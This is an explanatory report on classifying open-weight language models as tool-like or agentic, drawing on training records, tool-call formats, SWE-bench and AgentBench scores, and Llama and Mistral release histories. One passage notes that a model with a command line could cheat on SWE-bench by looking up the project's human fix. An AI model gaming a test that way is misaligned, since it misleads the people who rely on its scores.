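# Sorting the open-weight language models of 2023 to 2026 into tool-like and agentic classes

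## What makes a released model a tool or an agent?

A language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has learned. Companies such as Anthropic keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

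A release, meaning one dated set of weights, is tool-like if its developer trained it to answer questions and agentic if its developer trained it to work through tasks over many steps, running programs and reading the output. The early open-weight models of this period are tool-like, and many recent ones are agentic. "Tool-like" means that the model is itself a tool, not that it uses tools.

### Open weights and the stages of training

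*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from the commonly used "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Users can run and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it. The framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can undo the release. The developer then cannot see who runs the weights or for what purpose, and fixes reach only the users who choose to install them.

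The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model. In pre-training, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text over weeks or months. This produces a base checkpoint, which continues text but has had little or no training in following instructions. In post-training, supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing desirable outputs. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automated check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs correctly.

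Agentic reinforcement learning is the kind of reinforcement learning that matters most here. *VACE* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes it as training a model's weights from task outcomes. The model takes several turns, an environment such as a code repository or web browser responds to each one, and the reward depends on the outcome of the task.

Few developers let outsiders examine these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and it released the checkpoints, data and code for the models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The 32-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, the other to let the model handle longer documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement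 learning. Training up to the base checkpoint took roughly 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about 9 days.

Turning the text predictor into an assistant or an agent took about a sixth of the development time. The share may well be larger where a developer does heavy agentic training, but the Olmo case shows that one base model can be turned into several kinds of model in relatively little time. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds from the same base. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers. Instruct replies briefly, and its fine-tuning data includes examples of calling functions. RL-Zero went straight from the base checkpoint to reinforcement learning. A reader can therefore learn very little about a model's agency from its family name, so each release has to be classified separately.

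Open-weight models have no standard training recipe. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open model families through training stage by stage, finds that preference training comes before reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 and after it in Apertus 1.5. For most other families, outsiders have only the finished weights and whatever the developer chose to document.

### One failing test, fixed twice

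In this invented example, a shop's software has a function that turns the text of a price into a number. When a test passes it "1,200", the function returns 1 instead of 1200. The steps below follow the instructions that real systems use.

A model used as a tool answers once. A programmer pastes a function and its error message into a chat window, and the model replies with a corrected function and a sentence of explanation, without running any code. If the fault is in a helper function in another file, which the programmer did not paste, the model will suggest a plausible fix in the wrong place. The programmer finds this out only after copying the code over and rerunning the test.

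The same weights can run inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that a program can execute, such as a search or a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system).

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the available tools. The model's output is a command that runs the failing test. The scaffold executes it and adds the error message to the text the model receives next.
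2. The model outputs a search for the code that handles prices. The results include a helper, in a file nobody had mentioned, that cuts the text at the first comma.
3. The model outputs an edit to the helper, and the scaffold writes it to disk.
4. The model outputs a command that runs every test. The original one now passes, but another breaks, because the helper also serves European prices in which "3,50" means three and a half.
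5. A narrower edit and another run follow, and all the tests pass.
6. The model outputs a closing message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold stops.

The record of the outputs, calls and results is a trajectory. Both versions of the story use the same model weights, but in the second the scaffold returns the error messages to the model without a person passing them on.

Some of what looks like the model's own method is instructions written by the scaffold's author. A prompt reproduced in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) advises the model to explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, run it, and only then edit the source. Another, in *DPIAgent* (2026), permits one command at a time and asks for tests that fail on the current code and pass after the repair. Real runs are longer than the invented example. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that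 GPT-4, a closed model, took a median of 12 turns on the problems it solved in an early scaffold for software repair.

*SIA* (2026) divides an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, into the model's weights and a scaffold. The scaffold consists of a fixed system prompt, code that routes tool calls to the right program, code that extracts the final answer, and a grader. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness." According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some writers use "scaffold" for what exists before the run starts and "harness" for what operates during it, but in practice the two overlap.

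The boundary between model and system is less clear in consumer products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Similarly, Claude is a model and Claude Code is the scaffold around it.

The connection between model and scaffold can fail even when the model's actions are valid. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark of software repairs, describes runs in which the model wrote several valid actions in one turn and the scaffold executed only the last, so the work was submitted too early. Judged by the score alone, the failure would have seemed to be the model's. Some scaffolds, like the one in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), treat a task as finished only when checks on the files confirm the model's claim that it is.

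### Who wants the sorting

The demand comes largely from people who worry about AI systems that act on their own and who would like to build something else.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) places AI systems on a spectrum from passive tools, which supply information while the user takes the actions, to autonomous agents. He then assesses systems on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees danger where all three are high at once, and calls systems that avoid this combination and stay under human control "Tool AI". The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples with only one property each. An auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems that combine two of the properties are more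 useful but riskier, and need serious management.

Language models are general almost by design, and the open ones keep getting more capable. For them, Aguirre's test therefore depends largely on autonomy, which is roughly what the division into tool-like and agentic classes is meant to capture. The match is loose, since his own list of Tool AI includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents". The classification would still matter under his proposals, which include strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties and safe harbours for more limited systems. He also wants strong restrictions on what developers may release openly, because users can probably remove any safeguards built into an open model.

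In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, so removing one would remove most of the risk of losing control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals.

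They write that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and typically becomes so through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this account, nearly every chat model would have some agency, including those never trained on tool calls. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues later made a stricter argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Training of their system's central component, the Predictor, must never reward an answer for what happens after the system gives it. This excludes reinforcement learning that instils a preference about future states of the world. Agentic reinforcement learning seems to be an example of what they exclude, because the reward depends on the state in which the model leaves the repository.

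By Bengio's standard, a model starts to count as an agent soon after the base checkpoint, well before most engineers would call it one. The distinction also matters in practice for this programme, whose short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the harm another system's actions might do. Anyone choosing a model for that job would want to know whether it had already been trained for months to complete tasks.

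### The objection that weights are never agents

Many people who build these systems would call sorting models into tools and agents a category mistake. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that "a raw model is not an agent." It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that wraps model calls with external interaction, and treats a single answer as the limiting case with one call and no action. The invented test-repair example seems to support this view, since the same weights gave a passive reply in one setting and worked for six turns in the other.

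A model's performance can depend on the scaffold it runs in. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for software repair, in which GPT-4o, a closed model, solves 23.2% of problems in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that a benchmark score cannot be attributed to the weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's replies to questions are poor evidence of how it behaves in a scaffold, where the inputs are longer and messier and the outputs have effects, though the paper concedes that its case is still preliminary.

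Advocates of non-agentic AI accept much of this. Aguirre notes that wrappers can make language models into agents. He gives 90% odds that human-level agency will come from combining today's methods with other known techniques, and 5% odds that it will come from scaling alone. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even an untuned model can pursue goals if a scaffold puts the goals in the model's input, and that a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing that. Their 2026 safety argument covers the Predictor but leaves open its use inside an agentic system.

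A more radical version denies agency to the whole system. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that an agent must act with forethought, intention and self-reflection, and that AI remains a tool because machines cannot currently do so. This position concerns responsibility and human dignity. It does not distinguish one release from another, since it classes both Llama 2 and Kimi K2 as tools.

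The engineers' objection is harder to answer and is probably right about deployed systems, but it doesn't follow that the weights are interchangeable. The same survey shows that the choice of model affects scores at least as much as the choice of scaffold. With one small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the share of solved problems rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because these are closed models and the scores come from different reports. Still, the survey finds that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands can perform nearly as well as an elaborate one with the same model.

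*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a comparison in which weak models of 2 to 3 billion parameters could do worse with a minimal shell than with simple prompting. The gain from tools, meaning a model's score when it works step by step with tools minus its score on the same tasks when it answers once, can evidently be negative. If the same scaffold helps some models and hurts others, the difference lies in their weights and comes from training.

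The distinction between tool and agent matters more for open models. The provider of a closed model usually controls access to it, can monitor its use, and can withdraw a feature that causes trouble. With open weights, each downloader writes or borrows a scaffold, and no one has a list of the resulting systems. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set their pre-release warning thresholds more conservatively for this reason. Before those scaffolds are built, people can examine only the weights and the developer's account of how it trained them.

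Classifying a released model as a tool or an agent is therefore a forecast about systems that other people will build. Whether the release included a trained format for tool calls and whether the developer reports agentic reinforcement learning indicate how much work remains for someone who wants to build an agent. They don't indicate what permissions that person will grant it, or whether further training after release will move the model into the other class.

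## Which markers can be read from a release, and what rule sorts it?

Besides the weights, a release usually includes a model card, which describes what the model is for and how to run it, and a chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. Larger developers also publish test scores and a technical report on the training. Six facts in these documents help separate tool-like releases from agentic ones.

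| Marker | Where to read it | Use in the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call format | Chat template | Needed to pass the interface rule |
| Supervised training on trajectories | Technical report | Evidence that the model learned the format |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | Technical report | Needed to pass the training rule |
| Scores with tools | Published evaluations | Recorded as a check on the class |
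| Declared purpose | Model card | Recorded, not counted |
| Context length | Model card | Recorded, not counted |

### Formats and training records

Every chat template marks where each message begins and ends. A template designed for tools also marks where a tool call begins and ends, so a scaffold can find and run the call.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's model of the same name, gives such a format in full. One message lists the available tools and the arguments each accepts. To request a tool, the model outputs a special marker, the tool's name, a running number and the arguments. The scaffold returns the result under the same name and number, so the model can match results to requests even when it has made several in one turn. The model occasionally breaks this format, so Moonshot wrote a program that, once a tool call has begun, allows only output that fits it.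 The program is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads only the weights doesn't get it.

Structured tool-call formats are now common. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models, IBM's Granite and Mistral-Small produce structured tool calls without a wrapper script to translate their output. The paper also cites tests in which small changes to wording or format disrupted models that call tools.

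A template is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can edit the file and add a slot for tools. The important question is whether the developer trained the model on the format. There is direct evidence of this for Kimi K2, because Moonshot reports that part of the training data described tools in JSON, a common data format, so that other people's scaffolds would work with the model unchanged.

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers got models to use tools, first with prompting, then with supervised learning, and then with learning from rewards. Unlike prompting, the last two methods change a model's weights, and usually only a technical report shows whether a developer used them.

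In supervised training on trajectories, the model learns to reproduce records of tasks that a person or a stronger model has completed. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a model trained this way copies fixed patterns of tool use and struggles with errors that the examples did not cover. They argue that training by reward lets the model learn for itself when to call a tool and which one to use. In one of their examples, ToolRL, base models that had seen no demonstrations learned to correct their own faulty code.

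The evidence for a sharp difference is weaker than that account suggests. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that imitating a stronger model improves small models' agentic abilities, though they cite work in which reinforcement learning did more for long-horizon planning. After they applied reinforcement learning, models of 8 to 14 billion parameters beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several agentic benchmarks. This shows that the training worked, but not how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the new training data. Moonshot credits supervised training on filtered trajectories with significant gains in tool use.

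### Purpose and context length

A model's declared purpose is the easiest marker to read, and at least one published scheme relies on it. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), a study of how models treat the same content when it arrives by chat or through a tool, divides ten open-weight models into "agent-native" and "general". It counts a model as agent-native if the model's card advertises tool or agent use as a main objective of post-training. The researchers applied this rule without looking at their experimental results, and they matched the two groups for size.

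| Size | Agent-native | General |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 3 27B |
| 70 to 120 billion | gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-Next-80B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B |
| Over 200 billion | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B |

The scheme is quick, and a second reader would probably reach the same answers. Its weakness is that a model card is partly an advertisement. A developer can describe a model as built for agents without disclosing any agentic training, and can rewrite the card later while the weights stay the same. A plain card can also accompany a model with extensive tool training. The Qwen entries show the difficulty. *Same Payload, Different Channel* puts Qwen3-Next and the larger Qwen3-235B in different classes, whereas *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* describes the whole Qwen family as having dedicated agentic training. The sorting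 therefore records declared purpose mainly because a mismatch between the card and the technical report is a reason to reread both.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a more plausible marker. Agents need a lot of it because the scaffold normally sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history after 30 turns is 60,000 tokens long, and the model has read 930,000 tokens in total. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads (the units that relate one part of a text to another) as DeepSeek-V3, partly because the larger number would have increased the computation needed to process 128,000 tokens by 83%.

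A developer may give a model a long context window for summarising contracts rather than for agentic work. Moonshot's own tests suggest that long-context reasoning and agentic ability are only loosely connected. Its model Kimi K2 scored about two points below DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, on LongBench v2 and FRAMES, which test reasoning over long inputs. But Kimi K2 was far ahead when both models repaired software using tools. Almost every recent release also has a long context window, so this marker would do little to separate the two classes.

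### One decision or many

Zhang and colleagues express mathematically how training a chat model differs from training an agent. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of decision-making in terms of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning for chat models the process has a single step. The state is the prompt, the action *a* is the model's entire response, and the episode ends when the response does. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

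J(θ) = E[ r(a) ],

where r(a) is the score for the response and E is the average over the responses the model tends to give. Whether that score reflects human preferences or an automated check, there is only one action. A model that writes ten pages of reasoning before it answers a maths problem has still, in this sense, acted once.

Agentic reinforcement learning has a horizon T greater than one. At step *t* the world is in state sₜ, and the model takes an action aₜ, which may be text for a reader or a structured call that queries or changes something outside the model. The world then moves to a new state, with some uncertainty about which. The quantity to maximise becomes

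J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Here R is the reward at each step, and E averages over whole trajectories. R can be zero until the task is finished, or the developer can add smaller rewards for progress. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the reward for a successful repair is 1, a repair finished on the sixth turn is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, and one finished on the twelfth is worth about 0.90.

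The process is also partially observable, so the model never sees the full state. In the price-conversion example, the faulty helper function was part of the state from the start, but the model couldn't see it until a search found it. A model trained on single responses never has to decide what to look at next.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately build this kind of ignorance into their training tasks. The model might receive a short complaint that a shop's checkout service is failing. A second language model, playing the user, knows that a new version has just gone live and reveals this only if asked. The reward averages the share of subgoals completed and the share of necessary questions asked, and it drops to zero if the model does something forbidden, such as rebooting the system. The researchers generated 15,096 such tasks, and after training the model averaged 13.4 interactions per task.

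Their tools are simulated too, with a language model writing the replies. The formal definition of agentic reinforcement learning requires only an environment that responds to what the model does, so training in a simulation counts, but rewarding a model for writing one correct function call doesn't, because nothing responds to the call.

The names of algorithms in a technical report reveal little about a model's class. Zhang and colleagues describe PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, as serving both single-step and multi-step training. Moonshot's formula for Kimi K2 scores a response to a problem, which could describe single-step training. But a separate passage describes training on long, multi-turn tasks, in which the system waits for replies from a virtual machine or a code interpreter.

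### The two rules

Two rules follow from these markers.

- **Interface rule:** a release passes if it ships with a tool-call format that its developer trained it to use.
- **Training rule:** a release passes if its developer documents agentic reinforcement learning.

In the formal terms above, a release passes the interface rule if structured calls are among the actions the model has learned, and it passes the training rule if the developer rewarded the model over more than one step. A release that passes both rules is agentic, one that passes neither is tool-like, and one that passes only one is borderline.

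Kimi-K2-Instruct passes both and is agentic. Moonshot also published the base checkpoint, which precedes all of this post-training, and that release is tool-like.

Both rules are original to this classification, and no developer or standards body has adopted them. The published definitions classify things other than releases. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* both use a model-plus-harness definition, which applies to systems.

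The training rule is the more debatable of the two. A developer could train a model on a million expert trajectories, without reinforcement learning, and release a capable agent that the rule would class as borderline. There are two reasons to keep the rule anyway. First, Bengio and others who want non-agentic systems worry about rewarding models for task outcomes, so the rule tracks the property that concerns them. Second, it is easier to apply. Most recent assistants have been trained on some examples of tool use, so a rule based on supervised training would need a threshold for how many are enough, and developers seldom publish enough detail to apply one. Most borderline releases will be of this kind, with a trained format but no documented agentic reinforcement learning. The reverse will be rare, because a developer who trains a model in an environment needs some format for its actions.

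Both rules count only positive evidence. If a developer doesn't mention agentic reinforcement learning, that marker is recorded as "not disclosed", the release fails the training rule, and its class is provisional. The same applies if the template has a slot for tools but the developer gives no account of training on it. The class is firm if the developer states that there was no agentic reinforcement learning, or publishes the whole training recipe, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Zhang and colleagues list QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, among the systems that use agentic reinforcement learning, but a paper by outsiders isn't enough because the rule requires the developer's own account.

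An agentic label rests on two documented facts, but a release may be labelled tool-like only because its technical report is short. New disclosures can move a release towards the agentic class but rarely away from it, so the sorting probably undercounts agents, especially among developers who publish little.

Someone who needs a non-agentic model as a safety guardrail should treat "not disclosed" as a reason to choose another release, but someone who wants a coding agent can just try the model.

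### The gain from tools

When a developer doesn't say whether it trained a model for agentic tasks, high scores on such tasks may not settle the question, because they can be predicted from tests of more general skills. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts models' scores on four agentic benchmarks from their answers to a small selection of questions, about 100 in the main setting, taken from ordinary tests of skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Across 14 models, the prediction for a model left out of the fitting was off by less than 4% on average. The method also picked the better of two models about 85% of the time.

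General ability therefore explains much of the difference between models on agentic tests, and a high score with tools is poor evidence of agentic training. But this result rests on only fourteen models, and the ordinary tests included BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, so part of what the method measured may be tool training.

Subtracting a model's single-answer score from its score with tools gives the gain from tools and removes some of this general ability. Few developers publish both scores, but Moonshot did for Kimi K2 and several rivals on SWE-bench Verified.

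SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the change broke nothing else. In Moonshot's single-answer setting, the model wrote one patch and ran no tests. In the agentic setting, it had a command line, a file editor and one attempt at each problem.

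| Model | With tools (%) | Single answer (%) | Gain from tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 65.8 | 51.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 54.6 | 40.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.4 | 39.4 | −5.0 |

With tools, Kimi K2 solved 70 more of the 500 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 69 more, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 11 more, and Qwen3-235B solved 25 fewer. If the runs with and without tools are treated as independent samples, the standard error of each difference is about three percentage points. The gains of about 14 points for Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 are far too large to be sampling noise, but DeepSeek's 2-point gain is indistinguishable from zero, and Qwen's 5-point loss is only suggestive.

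Qwen3-235B beat DeepSeek-V3-0324 when each had to write a single patch but lost to it when both had tools. A buyer who judged them on ordinary coding questions would have picked the worse one for agent work. The three open models' scores were spread over about 15 points without tools and more than 31 with them. Kimi K2 had the largest gain of the three, which is consistent with the training rule, since Moonshot documents agentic reinforcement learning for that model.

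Moonshot's results also include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, whose gains would be 22.5 and 19.5 points. The table above omits them because Moonshot took their with-tools scores from Anthropic's publications but measured their single-answer scores itself, so subtracting one from the other would mix two companies' test setups.

### What the comparison can bear

Moonshot ran these tests itself and had a model to promote, though it thanks the teams behind the OpenHands scaffold and Multi-SWE-bench for their support. In its results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, changing the scaffold reversed the order of Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1. Kimi K2 scored 30.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 8.3% in Moonshot's own scaffold, but in Terminus, the default scaffold, Kimi K2 scored 25.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 30.3%.

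The two SWE-bench Verified settings differed in more than their tools. Moonshot allowed up to 16,384 output tokens for the single patch and 8,192 elsewhere. It also doesn't explain how the single-answer runs supplied the relevant code to a model that couldn't search for it. Part of the gain with tools may come from the model being able to find the right file.

All the models ran with thinking modes off, so they did no long reasoning before answering. This is fair to Kimi K2, which had no such mode, but it handicaps Qwen3-235B, which Moonshot ran in its developer's recommended no-thinking configuration. These figures cannot show whether reasoning would have turned Qwen's loss into a gain.

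Independent test results also depend on setup. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026. The scores of the models it reran improved significantly, although their weights had not changed. Epoch also deletes the later history of each project before a run, because a model with a command line could otherwise look up the human fix. Only models with tools can cheat this way, so leaving the history in place would inflate the measured gain from tools.

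The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution might not share. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so valid fixes failed before their behaviour was checked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

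The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch had estimated earlier. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. Given a single line of one description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote out the change. The projects are public, and many model developers train on public code.

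None of the four models in the gain table was among those three, and Moonshot's tests came about seven months earlier. The four were probably trained on some of the same code. Faulty tests lower the scores with and without tools alike, so the subtraction should cancel part of that error. Memorised answers are harder to correct for. A model that has memorised a fix doesn't need to search for the fault, so memorisation probably raises the score without tools more and makes the gain look smaller than it is. The direction of this effect is a guess, and nobody has measured its size for these models.

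OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. For releases from 2023 to 2025, however, SWE-bench Verified is often the only agentic coding score available. This report therefore records each release's gain from tools but sets no threshold for it. A large or negative gain is a reason to recheck a class that was assigned because the developer made no relevant statement.

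## When did the Llama and Mistral families gain tool calling?

Mistral AI added tool calling to its 7-billion-parameter model in version 0.3, which was available by 27 May 2024. Meta added it to Llama in version 3.1, released on 23 July 2024. Earlier releases in both families are tool-like, except possibly Mixtral 8x22B. The releases that gained tool calling are borderline because neither company documented agentic reinforcement learning for them.

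### Llama 2 and the calculator

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base checkpoint and as Llama 2-Chat, a version for conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they began post-training with public instruction data, but got better results from a smaller set of examples they had commissioned, and stopped collecting them at 27,540.

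Reinforcement learning from human feedback came next. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its basic training objective is to make this loss small:

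L = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

Here x is the prompt and any earlier conversation, y₁ is the response the annotator chose, y₀ is the one the annotator rejected, r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's.

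The reward depends on x and a single response, so the training is single-step, even though the conversations in Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns. Llama 2-Chat therefore fails the training rule, and it also fails the interface rule because Meta gave it no tool-call format.

Llama 2-Chat could use tools although Meta had never trained it to. Touvron and colleagues show one exchange in which the model read descriptions of several tools and called them in sequence. They also gave it a calculator and tested it on three sets of arithmetic word problems. It scored 67.1% on ASDiv, 69.2% on SVAMP and 82.4% on MAWPS. Toolformer, an earlier system trained to call tools, had scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%.

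Touvron and colleagues conclude that tool use can emerge spontaneously from alignment training, but their scores support a weaker claim. They don't report how Llama 2-Chat did on the same problems without the calculator, so its gain from tools is unknown. The 70-billion-parameter base model already solved 56.8% of GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, in ordinary testing, so much of the lead over Toolformer may come from Llama 2 being better at word problems. They also took the comparison scores from the Toolformer paper instead of rerunning the tests. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to follow written instructions can follow instructions for using a calculator.

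All the Llama 2 releases are tool-like. This classification is firm because Meta describes the post-training and states that the model had no training in tool use. Other researchers later fine-tuned Llama 2 into an agent, but each fine-tuned model is a new release, classified separately.

### How Llama 2 did as an agent in 2023

A month after the Llama 2 release, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on eight kinds of task, each expected to take 5 to 35 turns rather than the single action of a calculator call. The tasks included working at a Linux command line, querying databases, playing a card game, doing household chores in a text-based simulation and shopping on a mock website.

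The simple scaffold had the model write a thought and an action as ordinary text at each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed about 3,500 tokens.

Liu and colleagues calculated the benchmark's overall score by scaling each task so that the average model scored 1, then averaging the eight results. A model with an overall score of 1 is therefore about average for the group. The other columns give percentages.

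| Model | Overall | Command line | Household | Web shopping | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 4.01 | 42.4 | 78.0 | 61.1 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 2.32 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 64.1 | 20.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0.96 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 52.1 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.93 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.78 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.77 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
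| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.34 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 7.0 |

GPT-4 completed 39 of the test's 50 household tasks, and Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest Llama 2-Chat model, completed one. It came closest to GPT-4 on web browsing, where the score counts correct steps rather than finished tasks. The open models averaged 0.51 overall, and the commercial ones averaged 2.15.

Some of the failures were format errors. Across all 27 models, 53.3% of the database runs ended because the model's output broke the required format, and 64.1% of the household runs ended because the model chose an action that wasn't on the list. Liu and colleagues suspect that some models in the database task fell back on similar formats from their training data. Training the models on a tool-call format would probably have prevented many of these errors. It would have helped much less with the puzzle task, where 82.5% of runs used up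 their turns or got stuck repeating themselves.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat unexpectedly scored almost the same as the 13-billion-parameter version, so Liu and colleagues reran the tests to make sure. They suggest that the larger model needed more pre-training, since Meta had trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens.

Post-training seems to have mattered more. Vicuna 13B has the same base checkpoint as Llama 2-Chat 13B, but its developers fine-tuned it on people's conversations with OpenAI's models. It scored 0.93 to Llama 2-Chat's 0.77, and did much better at web shopping. Some of the test sets are small (the card game has only 20 test cases), so a gap of that size is weak evidence. Still, it fits the idea that two models built from the same base can differ as agents even when neither was trained to use tools.

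These results are from 2023 and don't show how open models perform now, but they serve as a check on the sorting. Llama 2-Chat could call a calculator but nearly always failed at tasks that needed many steps, as one would expect of a tool-like model.

### Mistral 7B and its three instruct versions

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) is mostly about making a small model fast and cheap to run, and covers post-training in one paragraph. The team made Mistral 7B Instruct by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, without proprietary data or "training tricks". They present it as a simple demonstration that the base model is easy to tune. The paper doesn't mention tool calls.

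"Mistral 7B" proposes, among other uses, that Mistral 7B Instruct sort messages into "acceptable" or one of several harmful categories. This job is tool-like because it takes one answer. On the developers' own test set, 99.4% of the messages the model passed as acceptable really were, and it passed 95.6% of all the acceptable ones.

This first instruct version is tool-like. The classification is fairly firm, because the paragraph covers all the post-training and undisclosed training in an environment is unlikely.

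Mistral disclosed less about the next versions. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024), a study that used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, reports that the model could take in 32,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000 for the original base model. Nothing indicates that it had a tool-call format. Its classification as tool-like is provisional because Mistral didn't publish an account of its training.

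Mistral-7B-Instruct gained function calling, another name for tool calling, in version 0.3. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* lists it as one of three changes from version 0.2, along with a vocabulary of 32,768 entries and support for a new tokenizer called v3.

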